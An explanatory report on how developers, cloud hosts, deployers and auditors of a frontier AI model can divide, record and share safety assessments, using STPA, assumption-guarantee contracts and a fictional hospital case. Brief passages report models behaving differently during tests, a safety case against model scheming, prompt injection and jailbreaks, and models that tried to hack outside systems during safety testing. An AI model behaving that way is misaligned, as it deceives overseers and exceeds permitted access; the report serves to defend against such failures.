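# Coordinating repeated safety assessment across the developers, deployers and auditors of a frontier AI model

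## The organisations behind one AI model and what each can see

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to models no more than a year behind the best. Such a model usually reaches the public through several organisations. One company trains it, a second may run it in its data centres, and many others build it into products and services. Each can test its own part for safety, and some bring in outsiders to check. Coordinated assessment combines and repeats these checks so that someone can judge the risk from all the parts together.

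*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces links among about 9,700 organisations that build, supply or use AI, using more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. The map leaves out private deals and is densest around the 36 large model companies from which the search began. Only a few of the roles in this network matter for assessing any one model.

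### Who controls what

The developer trains the model and controls its updates and its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it produces. It knows the training process, the test results and the failures it has already found, but much less about how people use the model. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers understand the limitations of their models but not what customers will do with them. A developer that publishes its weights loses most of its remaining view of how the model is used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model and that people can run it where no one is monitoring.

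If the developer does not run the model for customers itself, a cloud platform hosts it and controls the machines, the customer accounts and the interface that receives requests. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes large cloud companies as potential gatekeepers that can decide who reaches a smaller company's model. It also reports that AI services typically billed by the request and made few, if any, checks on customers' identities or intentions. A host may therefore know how many requests a customer sent without knowing what the customer's product does.

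The deployer uses the model in a product, service or internal process. It writes instructions for the model, connects it to data and tools, and chooses who will use it. It knows the setting better than anyone else in the chain, but it typically has no access to the model's internals and often has little information about training and testing. Reed and colleagues add that deployers are often smaller and less technically able than developers, although they customise the model in the places where harm occurs. Large business customers, however, can exert real influence over model and cloud companies, according to Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, while individual consumers mostly have influence in aggregate.

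The word "deployer" needs care in contracts because its meaning varies. The EU's AI Act uses it for the organisation that uses an AI system, and calls the system's developer the "provider". Reed and colleagues reserve "deployer" for the firms between the developer and the user, which adapt a model for a specific purpose. Here the word covers both the firms that adapt a model and the organisations that use the resulting system.

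An auditor is an independent outside body that uses non-public information to check a company's safety claims and practices. It controls its own conclusions but sees only what the company gives it access to. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant this access through one-off contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Developers can keep some of this influence even when outsiders get employee-like access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns such audits, suggests non-disclosure agreements, a chance for the developer to correct facts, and possibly exit clauses that would let the developer withdraw before publication. Exit clauses should worry deployers most, because a deployer cannot tell an audit that ended without publication from one that never took place.

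Regulators set legal duties and can penalise firms that breach them. How much they can see depends heavily on what the firms they supervise can explain. Reed and colleagues point out that regulation assumes the regulated firm knows the risks of its activity and can control them. But when a bank or hospital relies on an autonomous AI system, much of that knowledge and control lies with suppliers that its regulator may not supervise.

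The last group is affected third parties, the people and organisations that the model's use harms although they are not its users. Reed and colleagues use the word "recipient" for someone who experiences the AI's action and had no part in producing it. These people control nothing and see only the outcome, and they may not learn that a model was involved. Even listing them is difficult for a general-purpose model, because it isn't tied to one setting and some of its harms appear far from where it is used. Self-driving cars, by contrast, are used on roads, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard that lists the groups with a stake in them, including pedestrians, taxi unions and parking enforcers.

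One company often holds several of these roles. Cen and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. Some cloud companies also train their own models. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list who depends on whom, or who is responsible for the points where two companies' systems connect. An agreement that assigns assessment duties therefore has to name the role as well as the company.

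### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which an actor cannot see. How far away it lies depends on the actor and the chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but it may know nothing about the links after that. Even within the horizon its view is partial, because it can know who a supplier is without knowing how the supplier tested its product.

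This is a serious problem for risk assessment, which requires knowing both how the developer built the model and what people do with it. The developer cannot anticipate every use, while the customer cannot inspect the training and may be unable to reassess the model when the developer updates it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no actor knows or controls enough of both ends of the chain to assess the risks reliably. They call risk management approaches "arguably not appropriate" for such chains.

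That conclusion, which would make coordinated assessment futile if it held in full, is based on companies that each work with what they can already see. The same paper proposes ways to help them see further along the chain, such as checks on customers' identity and purpose like those that banks perform, monitoring for misuse, records of how data moves between companies, and legal duties to disclose who works with whom. Cobbe and colleagues expect all of this to be difficult, and they warn that customer checks and misuse monitoring reach only one or two steps along the chain. Their argument is strong against a risk assessment that one company makes alone, but weaker against one that several companies build from shared evidence, a case they did not examine.

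Shared evidence has limits too. Reed and colleagues ask why a firm that uses AI may be unaware of a risk its suppliers have built in. A supplier may know about the risk and keep it confidential, most likely for commercial reasons, or may have created it without noticing. The risk may also come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, and appear only once the system is in use. Disclosure helps when somebody already knows about the risk, but it cannot reveal a fault that arises only when the companies' parts are combined.

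### The cascade

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call this interaction a cascade, in which components that different organisations run feed into one another and their effects accumulate. A component can be almost anything that shapes the system's behaviour, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places before the user's message), a safety filter, a database lookup or a user's stored preferences. Some components add information, some change how the model handles it, and others remove material or reformat the answer. Together, they can reinforce, weaken or cancel each other's effects.

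Their example is a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee types that they are feeling overwhelmed. A company database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service reads the combined material and classifies it as a crisis. That classification triggers a crisis plan, which goes to the company's server. The server passes the plan and the context to a language model, which writes a reply suited to a crisis. A remark about a stressful moment can become a high-priority case with a formal report on file without any step malfunctioning.

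Ordinary testing is poorly suited to catching it. Someone testing the language model alone would find that it responds sensibly to a crisis. Someone testing the finished chatbot as a black box might notice the overreaction but could not tell which component caused it. Finding the cause is harder still because each organisation generally sees and controls only the components it manages. *Position is Power* (2025) describes the same problem with system prompts, where each organisation in the chain can add a prompt that significantly alters the model's behaviour but can see only its own.

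Neumann and Singh argue from illustrations and a reading of current audit practice. They do not count real failures, so their paper cannot show how often cascades do serious harm. The mechanism is harder to doubt, because Cobbe and colleagues had already warned that statistical guarantees may not hold for a combination of separately tested systems, and that different teams may have tested those systems against different threats.

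### Evaluations, risk assessments and audits

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model or system can do or tends to do. A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely and how severe harms are. It draws on evaluations and on evidence that testing a model cannot provide, such as who will use it, how many people depend on it and who would catch a mistake.

Other industries separate risk from capability more strictly than AI does. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that limits risk directly: failures that would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Frontier developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which the developer must add safeguards. Reaching a threshold indicates that a model could contribute to some harm, but thresholds often leave out the surrounding conditions that make the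 harm likely or unlikely. A developer's evaluation results are useful evidence for a deployer, but the deployer still has to assess the risk of its own use.

In an audit, by contrast, the auditor checks whether a company's claims are true and compares its practices with a standard, sometimes running new evaluations. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it.) Audits also differ in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor could rule out significant deception. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

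The case for an outside auditor starts from a conflict of interest, since the people who judge a model's safety work for the company that wants to release it. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) calls self-evaluation by developers "structurally incapable" of ensuring safety. Brundage and colleagues take the milder view that audits complement internal work, and the evidence they cite fits that view better. British and American government institutes tested models before release and found problems, which the developers then fixed.

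Brundage and colleagues propose auditing developers but not companies that only deploy models. They reason, fairly, that improvements to a model benefit every product built on it, and that an audit of a deployer would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. But even a clean audit of the developer leaves a deployer's own prompts, data and tools unexamined. Brundage and colleagues also accept that high-risk settings need their own assessments.

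### Why one assessment before release is not enough

Part of the problem is already present at release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Test conditions differ from ordinary use, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently during tests.

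The gap then widens, because almost everything the testers held fixed can change. Developers update their models regularly. Any organisation in the chain can rewrite its system prompt, and the others may never know. Tools change too, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited human supervision) can switch tools in the middle of a task. Neumann and Singh expect agents to find and select outside services as they work, so that the chain of suppliers differs from one request to the next. An agent's behaviour can also shift through accumulated interaction, without anyone editing anything, which Reed and colleagues call "runtime behavioural drift".

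Users change too, and some are hostile. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that attackers injected malicious prompts into working AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025. A developer can test a model's resistance to such attacks in advance, but not against methods that nobody has devised yet or inside a customer's system that does not exist yet.

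Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They want each conclusion to carry validity conditions, which are stated facts that must stay true for it to hold. Someone then has to monitor those facts, but according to *The Watchtower Imperative*, fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they have in use, and among small firms the share is 9%. Only 9% of the AI-based medical tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after launch. These figures are second-hand and concern AI systems in general, so they are weak evidence about frontier models, but they do suggest that many deployers would not notice when an old assessment stopped being true.

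### An invented example: the hospital group

The following case is fictional, and later sections return to it. A developer trains a frontier AI model and sells access to it through a cloud host. A group of six hospitals connects the model to the website where patients write to their care teams. The model answers routine messages about appointments, medicines and preparation for tests, and a nurse takes over any message that the system flags as urgent. The hospital group wrote the system prompt and gave the model access to the appointment calendar and each patient's list of medicines. The host runs its own content filter on every reply. A month before launch, an auditor completed a review of the developer, and the hospital group read the public summary.

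Hopkins and colleagues also used a health-care chain to illustrate how a party's position and power affect its chance of getting a harm put right. The hospital case starts earlier, with what each party knows on the first day.

| Party | Knows on the first day | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained the model; its evaluation results, including a weakness with long lists of medicines; the date of the next update | That a hospital group uses the model to answer patients; the hospital's prompt and data connections |
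| Host | The hospital group's account and volume of requests; which version of the model is running; the rules of its own filter | How the developer tested the model; what patients ask about; whether the filter removes anything they need |
| Hospital group | Its prompt, its patients and its staffing; the results of its own trial on 500 old messages | The weakness with long lists of medicines; the filter's rules; the date of the next update |
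| Auditor | The developer's internal test records and safety procedures, as far as the contract allowed; the weakness with medicines, which the public summary omits | That the hospital group is a customer; anything that the host or the hospital group added |

That morning a patient asks whether it is safe to take a second painkiller with the one already on the list. The hospital has prompted the model to keep replies short and reassuring. The model drafts three sentences, one of which warns about overdose, as the model did in the developer's evaluations. The host's filter deletes that sentence because it mentions overdose. The patient sees the other two, which say that many people take both medicines and that the care team is happy to help with further questions.

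The prompt, the model and the filter each worked as their owners intended. The hospital's trial included no questions of this kind, and the auditor never examined the filter or the prompt. The system did not flag the message as urgent, so no nurse read it. The patient received a polite answer from the hospital, so they have no reason to complain.

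## Dividing the assessment work and recording what each part assumes

In the hospital case, each organisation checked its own part and nobody checked whether a warning would reach the patient. The parties can avoid this by first listing the harms they want to prevent, then drawing a diagram of who controls what and who reports to whom. They use the diagram to assign each harm to a named assessor and to look for harms that nobody has taken. Each assessor then records what it assumed about the other parties in reaching its conclusions, and somebody has to guarantee each of those assumptions.

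### Listing the harms and drawing the controls

Safety engineers have a method for the first two steps, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson and John Thomas published a handbook on it in 2018, and industries such as aviation, rail and car-making use it. STPA looks for inadequate control, which can cause harm even when every part works as intended, whereas many older methods look for parts that fail. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method's four stages to an AI company.

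Analysts begin with losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as injury to a patient who followed a reply. Losses need not be physical. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) tries STPA on three AI systems, and its losses for a medical one include patient privacy and a doctor's reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. "A patient receives a reply about medicines without a warning they need" is a hazard, because some patients will act on the reply. Analysts then restate the hazard as a constraint, in this case that every reply about medicines must carry the warnings the patient needs.

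The second stage is to draw a diagram of the control structure. A controller is any person, team, company or program that makes decisions affecting another part of the system. Arrows pointing down are control actions, such as releasing an update or changing a filter rule, and arrows pointing up are feedback. Each controller has a "process model", which is its beliefs about what it controls. According to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), analysts typically consult designers, managers, engineers and operators, and may work from interviews and technical documents. If several companies share one AI model, each will probably have to draw its own part of the diagram, since none can see the whole chain.

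In the third stage, analysts go through every control action and ask how it could lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities:

- The controller does not take the action.
- The controller takes it, and it causes a hazard.
- The controller takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order.
- The action lasts too long or stops too soon.

For the host's filter, the second possibility is that the filter deletes a warning the patient needs. For the developer's updates, it is that the developer releases an update that makes the model worse at handling long lists of medicines while a hospital relies on the model to read them.

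Analysts then look for loss scenarios, the reasons why an unsafe action might happen. In the update example, the developer knows that the model is weak on long lists but believes that few customers use it that way. The hospital group could correct this belief, because it knows how many medicines its patients take. But the diagram shows the developer's updates passing through the host to the hospital group, with no arrow from the hospital group back to the developer. A missing feedback line is easier to notice in a drawing than in a written description. Rismani and colleagues found that such gaps between teams were a common cause in their cases. For instance, model developers often used data that another group had collected earlier, with no channel between the two groups.

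### What researchers found when they applied it to frontier AI

Mylius examined a company that uses an AI agent for its own research, with several safeguards around the agent. From a list of 18 hazards, the study focused on the loss of confidential work and traced four unsafe control actions to their causes, which were both technical and organisational. A safeguard command failed because of a bug, and nobody had arranged to check that it had worked. Staff delayed a shutdown under pressure to finish important research, and the security team lacked the authority to insist on it.

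Mylius argues that the workshops and expert discussions developers currently rely on may miss such causes. This is plausible, but the study did not test the two approaches side by side, and Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same things. The best evidence on how much work STPA takes comes from Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying it to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial did not concern frontier models, but it suggests that a small team can do useful work.

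In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a generic developer, reconstructed from public documents, that uses a coding agent internally. They combined STPA with two related methods. The first compares a stated plan of control with what a complete plan would need. Using it, they found four control actions with no named owner, including incident reporting and the power to pause or restrict the agent. The documents identify someone who could expand the agent's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. They also describe safeguards, such as lists of permitted commands, but do not specify who updates those lists.

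The STPA part of the study found that a shutdown order could arrive too late, for example because approval takes too long or the warning signal is still waiting in a queue. The third method, which examines how ordinary work varies from day to day, suggested that a new model can replace the old one overnight while the monitoring remains tuned to the old one. Deployers therefore have a strong reason to ask about the host's and developer's monitoring whenever the model version changes.

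Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a duty with no publicly identified owner may have one inside the company, and they did not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in practice. Different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams from the same documents. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several people do the analysis and compare their lists. A larger gap in the evidence is that neither study of frontier AI looked beyond a single company. A chain of companies has more boundaries where a feedback line can be missing, but its members also have less reason to share their diagrams with each other.

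### Giving each harm an assessor

Loss scenarios indicate who should assess a harm, because they connect it to the party that controls its cause. One system that Rismani and colleagues studied warns clinicians that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. If the warning contributes to a wrong diagnosis, the cause might be the data, the model's training, or a clinician's misunderstanding of the alert. A different team is responsible for each cause, and more than one cause can apply. An audit of the model's accuracy would not reveal the clinician's misunderstanding.

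A reasonable rule is to assign each hazard to the party that can change its cause, and to list who must supply evidence. In the hospital case, the developer would assess the model's answers on long medicine lists, and the hospital group would assess whether nurses see urgent messages in time. The missing warning is harder to assign because the prompt, the model and the filter all affect it, but it still needs one lead assessor. The hospital group is the best choice because it is the only party that sees both the patient's question and the reply the patient receives.

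The parties can then check the list for hazards with no assigned assessor. They should do the same for control actions, as Carlucci and colleagues did, because a hazard can have an assessor while nobody has the authority to act on the result. Hazards with two assigned assessors also need attention, since each party may believe the other is doing the work.

### Matching assumptions to guarantees

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets some goal. When the goal is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case, and it covers a particular use in a particular setting. Writing one for a whole chain of organisations is difficult. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) describes an attempt to do so for a self-navigating ferry. The argument needed too many steps with too many dependencies, and the responsible parties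 did not necessarily want to share all their details with each other. AI developers and their customers have the same difficulty.

The ferry team divided the case into modules. Each module rests on a contract, K = (A, G), in which G is a guarantee and A is the set of assumptions behind it. A party satisfies its contract if G holds whenever everything in A holds, so the contract guarantees nothing when an assumption is false. For example, the ferry's motion planner guarantees a safe next position, assuming that it receives data on every obstacle and that somebody has set a valid route and a safe minimum distance. The sensing system guarantees the obstacle data, and the ferry's deployer guarantees the route and the distance.

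McGeorge and Glomsrud use a separate module for each contract and each link between contracts. Assessors test a contract by asking whether its guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions were true. They test a link by asking whether one party's guarantee could be true while the assumption that depends on it is false. If it could, the party giving the guarantee has to strengthen it, or the other party has to rely on a weaker assumption, which probably means changing something else.

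Some assumptions are beyond any supplier's control. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. Detection relies on the assumption that body heat will show through the workers' clothes. No other component can ensure this, so the site may have to restrict what people wear. Similarly, a deployer may have to give up a use of the model for which no one will offer a guarantee.

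When an assessor reaches a conclusion, the assumptions it still depends on become its validity conditions. Each condition should be specific enough for someone to check, such as "The host is running the version we tested, with the filter rules of 3 March." If the condition were "The model is reliable", nobody could tell when it had stopped being true. Each condition also needs a person who will notice a change and tell the other parties, who can then decide whether to reassess. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which concerns commitments by AI agents, likewise asks who takes responsibility for each assumption.

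A recorded guarantee may still be wrong. In an example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the system records a payment as within budget, although the service may have charged extra fees. Organisations seem to rarely check their records against what happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real outcomes. Each guarantee should therefore come with its supporting evidence, or at least the name of someone who has examined that evidence.

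### RobotCorp

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to use a developer's safety case as a module in a customer's safety case. The customer is RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots that work beside people. It wants an AI agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The developer's safety case is real. It is an argument that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims that its operators do not share).

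The module did not fit, partly because Google DeepMind had made its claim about use inside Google, where it could assume its own oversight. A customer buys the model without that oversight. The two companies also meant different things by harm. Reviewers took Google DeepMind's "severe harm" to mean losses above a billion dollars, whereas RobotCorp would not accept a loss above ten million dollars or a single death. Some objections to Google DeepMind's argument also remained unresolved.

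RobotCorp therefore assured its own configured system, which included the model as RobotCorp had set it up, the software connecting it to the company's tools, its permissions, the checks on its code and the physical limits on the robots. It relied on the base model but left it outside the assurance boundary. The main claim was that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months would be below 1 in 10,000. The claim about code checks applied only to a stated model version, connecting software and set of permissions. If any of these changed, the agent could propose code but not add it to the product until RobotCorp had repeated the checks. This is a good validity condition because RobotCorp can look up all three, provided that its supplier announces new versions.

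The exercise tested a way of working and produced no evidence that such a system would be safe. Most of the evidence for the new controls was still "to be gathered", and nobody had derived the figure of 1 in 10,000. The team eventually stopped asking whether to deploy the agent and asked whether to fund more work on the controls, which was sensible given what it had found.

RobotCorp also shows how dividing the work can leave a harm unassessed. It assigned every scenario to exactly one branch (human malice, AI mistakes or AI scheming), with mixed cases going to the branch for their main cause. The team developed only the scheming branch. When it compared its safety case with guidance on human insiders, it noticed that the agent might help an outside attacker reach the company's systems. The safety case had left misuse to a separate one, which the project did not write. Parties that divide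 harms by cause should check most carefully for harms that have two causes.

Barrett and colleagues want developers to treat their models as components and supply safety cases that state the conditions of use and known failures, as suppliers of railway and car parts do. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain why this is hard even for a motor. An electric car might have one motor on each wheel or a single motor on the rear axle, and anyone assessing the motor apart from the car has to consider every arrangement. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses, so developers can probably offer only narrow guarantees, such as how accurately one version reads medicine lists up to a certain length. Even a guarantee that narrow would have given the hospital group important information that the public audit summary left out.

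### The hospital group's assumptions

Suppose the hospital group suspends replies about medicines and asks the other parties to help it fill in a table. Each party writes down its assumptions before seeing what the others are willing to guarantee.

| Who assumes it | Assumption | Who guarantees it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | The model's draft warns about dangerous combinations of medicines | Developer, for lists of up to ten medicines | Partial match; nurses answer patients with longer lists |
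| Hospital group | The model version stays the same until the hospital group has tested the next one | Host, with 30 days' notice of any change | Match |
| Hospital group | A warning in the model's draft reaches the patient | Nobody | Gap |
| Hospital group | The auditor's conclusions apply to the model in use | Auditor, for the version named in its report | Match until the next update |
| Developer | Customers' instructions do not discourage warnings | Hospital group, after rewriting its "short and reassuring" prompt | Match after a change |
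| Host | The customer has staff to deal with emergencies | Hospital group, whose nurses answer flagged messages within 15 minutes | Match for flagged messages only |

The hospital group found the gap by tracing a reply through the diagram. The model drafts the reply, the host's filter edits it and the website displays it. The developer guarantees that the draft contains a warning, and the host guarantees that its filter removes text about overdose. Each party does what it promised, so each contract passes the first of McGeorge and Glomsrud's questions. The gap appears with the second question, whether the draft could contain a warning that the patient doesn't see. This could happen because the filter edits the draft before the patient sees it, and no party had promised that the warning would remain after filtering.

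The host could fix this by exempting medicine warnings from the filter for this customer, or by sending a signal whenever the filter removes something, so that a nurse reads the message before any reply goes out. The signal means more work for the nurses, but it catches deletions that nobody predicted and adds a feedback line that the diagram lacked. If the parties choose the signal, "the host signals every deletion" becomes a validity condition of the hospital group's assessment.

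### Whether the parts can be assessed separately

A serious objection to this approach is that AI components affect each other too strongly for anyone to assess them separately. One example is the cascade, in which sound components combine to cause harm. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can reach a forbidden goal together when neither could alone. If the forbidden goal *f* requires capabilities *u*₁ and *u*₂, and each agent has only one of them, then each agent passes its own check but the pair fails.

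Spera also examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several things at once. Such dependencies are therefore common, but the figure does not measure how often they cause harm. The same paper proposes a partial remedy, covered by a provisional patent, which is to list every capability and every rule for combining them, then compute everything the combined system can reach. The computation is fast, but it cannot find a combination missing from the rules.

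In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent able to write and run programs, whether it will run a dangerous one. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can decide this in principle, but it can take impractically long. They also conclude that agents proven safe individually can be unsafe in a group. These results do not prevent assessors from reaching a well-supported judgement about one system that has only a few restricted tools.

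The experimental evidence is more useful for deciding what to test. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose memory, instructions and tools change as they work. In one illustration, an update to the instructions adds Bob to a group that may use the company's bank accounts, and an update to the memory adds an account. Either change is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the money. The experiments paired only updates that had proved safe and useful alone. In a banking test, 22 of 157 pairs caused a safety violation. In a much broader set of tasks, 19 of 1,243 did. Some failures needed three updates, even though every smaller combination had passed.

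The study's results, including the rates of 14% and 1.5%, all come from one mid-sized open model, so they cannot predict how often a frontier system would fail in this way. The study does show that approving each change separately is not enough, even without an attacker. Current tests may not catch these failures either. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) reports that many benchmarks still examine one boundary at a time, while real failures cross several.

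The best reply to the objection is to include tests of the combined system in modular assessment. McGeorge and Glomsrud already require a separate check of every link, but that covers only the interactions somebody has thought of. The hospital group should also send test questions through the complete path, including its own prompt, the current model and the host's filter, and read what a patient would see. The developer can suggest questions that the model handles badly. Rerunning the hospital group's first trial would not be enough, because it would miss the painkiller question again.

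Nobody can test every combination, since three kinds of component with ten stored states each already produce 1,300. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that checks only the interactions active in the current task, just before the agent acts. It reduced the failure rate to 1.27% or less while checking between a fifth and a third of the agent's proposed actions. But the monitor needs access to all the components, which have different owners in a chain of companies. The hospital group can instead use its diagram to choose which combinations to test, starting with the prompt, model version and filter rules that a question about medicines passes through. Those are few enough to test together each time one of them changes.

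## Sharing findings between developers, deployers and auditors

The hospital group's table of assumptions was accurate when the parties filled it in. It will stay accurate only if each party tells the others about new test results, failures and changes. If the developer or the auditor had told the hospital group before launch about the model's weakness with long lists of medicines, the group could have kept such questions away from the model.

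### What each party should send

The right level of detail depends on what the recipient can do. A developer can change the model, so it needs the input and the model version that produced a failure. A deployer can restrict a use, add a human check or switch the system off, so it needs to know when the failure happens and how bad it can be. An auditor needs enough detail to judge whether its published conclusions still hold.

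A schedule for the hospital case might look like this. The times are illustrative, and the law may demand faster reports of serious incidents.

| Finding | From and to | Form and detail | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Developer to host, hospital group and auditor | A record for each model version: the task, test conditions, score and typical failures | With each new version |
| Known limits | Developer to host and hospital group | A short notice: when the model fails, how badly, and what to do meanwhile | Within two days; at once if patients are at risk |
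| Change notices | Developer to host, then host to hospital group | What will change, which tests the developer has rerun, which guarantees will lapse | 45 days ahead to the host, 30 to the hospital group |
| Incidents | Hospital group to developer and host | The question without identifying details, the reply, the version numbers and the harm; the host adds the model's draft | First report within a day; causes later |
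| Near misses | Hospital group to developer and host | The same record in brief | Weekly; at once if one recurs |
| Configuration details | Hospital group to developer and auditor | A summary of the prompt, tools, data and users; the full prompt if an investigation needs it | Before launch and before each change |
| Flaws | Auditor to whoever can fix them, then to those exposed | Full steps for the fixer; a description and a workaround for the others | Same day if serious |
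| Unresolved recommendations | Auditor to the developer's board and the hospital group | Each recommendation, its status and the reason for any refusal | Every quarter |

The change notice has two dates because the host cannot give 30 days' notice unless the developer tells it about the change earlier. An urgent security fix cannot wait that long, so the developer should send the notice with the fix, and nurses should check replies about medicines until the hospital group has rerun its tests.

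Near misses are easily overlooked because nobody has a reason to complain. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, want developers to report them alongside actual incidents, and point out that a public database with more than 2,000 reports of AI harms leaves them out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of six large AI companies, prefers voluntary sharing for near misses in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It worries that serious cases would be hard to find if companies had to report every anomaly to the authorities. That is a reasonable argument against requiring reports to regulators, but a developer that supplies a hospital should still want to hear about near misses.

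Outside testers need configuration details too. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to hack outside systems during safety tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes a source as saying that in some of these cases the test environment had internet access and the companies involved had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A short description of the set-up, approved by the companies beforehand, would probably have exposed the disagreement.

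Whoever receives an auditor's recommendations should check whether they were carried out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a voluntary commitment that six AI companies made at the White House in September 2026. The commitment calls for an independent committee of each company's board to receive auditors' reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems. Deployers that rely on the audit also want those problems fixed, so their contracts should entitle them to a list of the ones that remain unresolved.

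Recommendations are easier to follow up if the auditor writes each one as a separate item. OpenAI used this kind of process for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. It had retrained the model to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it, which would take substantial resources to repeat. Over several weeks, OpenAI sent its test records and methods to outside assessors, who returned structured recommendations.

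### Documentation and flaw reports

Model documentation takes the least effort to share, since developers can give every customer the same document. Developers already publish model cards or system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Kolt and colleagues propose adding the code and data behind the evaluations, and a record of every safety incident with its causes and the developer's response. They would send this material to governments, other developers and independent experts, but they do not list the businesses that build on the models. A hospital that uses a model arguably has a more immediate use for a record of its past failures than a rival developer does.

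A public document also has to suit every reader, so it may state that the model makes mistakes with complex medical information but omit that accuracy falls after the tenth medicine. Customers have little reason to reread it after launch. The developer should therefore send changes directly to the customers who rely on a guarantee and ask them to confirm they have read the changes.

Coordinated flaw disclosure comes from software security. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the organisation that can fix it. That organisation confirms receipt, reproduces the flaw and agrees on a publication date with the finder. The delay allows time for a repair, and the fixed date makes it harder to suppress the report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, generally allows 90 days for a repair.

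This procedure does not fit AI flaws perfectly. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) often works on several companies' models, so the finder may have to warn all of them. There may also be no complete fix. The developer can retrain the model or block known versions of the attack, but it can rarely show that the weakness is gone.

For some flaws, it is also unclear who is responsible. If a nurse had reported the deleted overdose warning to the developer, the developer could have correctly replied that its model had written the warning. The parties therefore need one address for reports and one person who forwards each report to everyone who controls a relevant component. They should also promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith, because testing a safeguard often breaks the terms of service.

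### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The best-known agreement for sharing between AI companies is the Forum's. Its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
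- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or the ability to act autonomously

Sharing is voluntary, and the agreement limits how recipients may use what they learn. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including evaluations, safeguards, incident response and safety research.

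Deployers are outside the agreement unless they are also members. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run large cloud platforms, are members, but their membership does not cover their customers. None of the nine permitted uses mentions warning customers, although a member could use what it learns to improve a safeguard that protects them. Most of the hospital group's findings, such as a filter that deletes a medicine warning, would probably not qualify, because the Forum designed the agreement for serious risks to national security and public safety, like weapons and cyberattacks.

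In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced a plan to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. Ordinary deployers would not be included at first. In September the Forum's *Publications* page still listed no announcement of a wider agreement.

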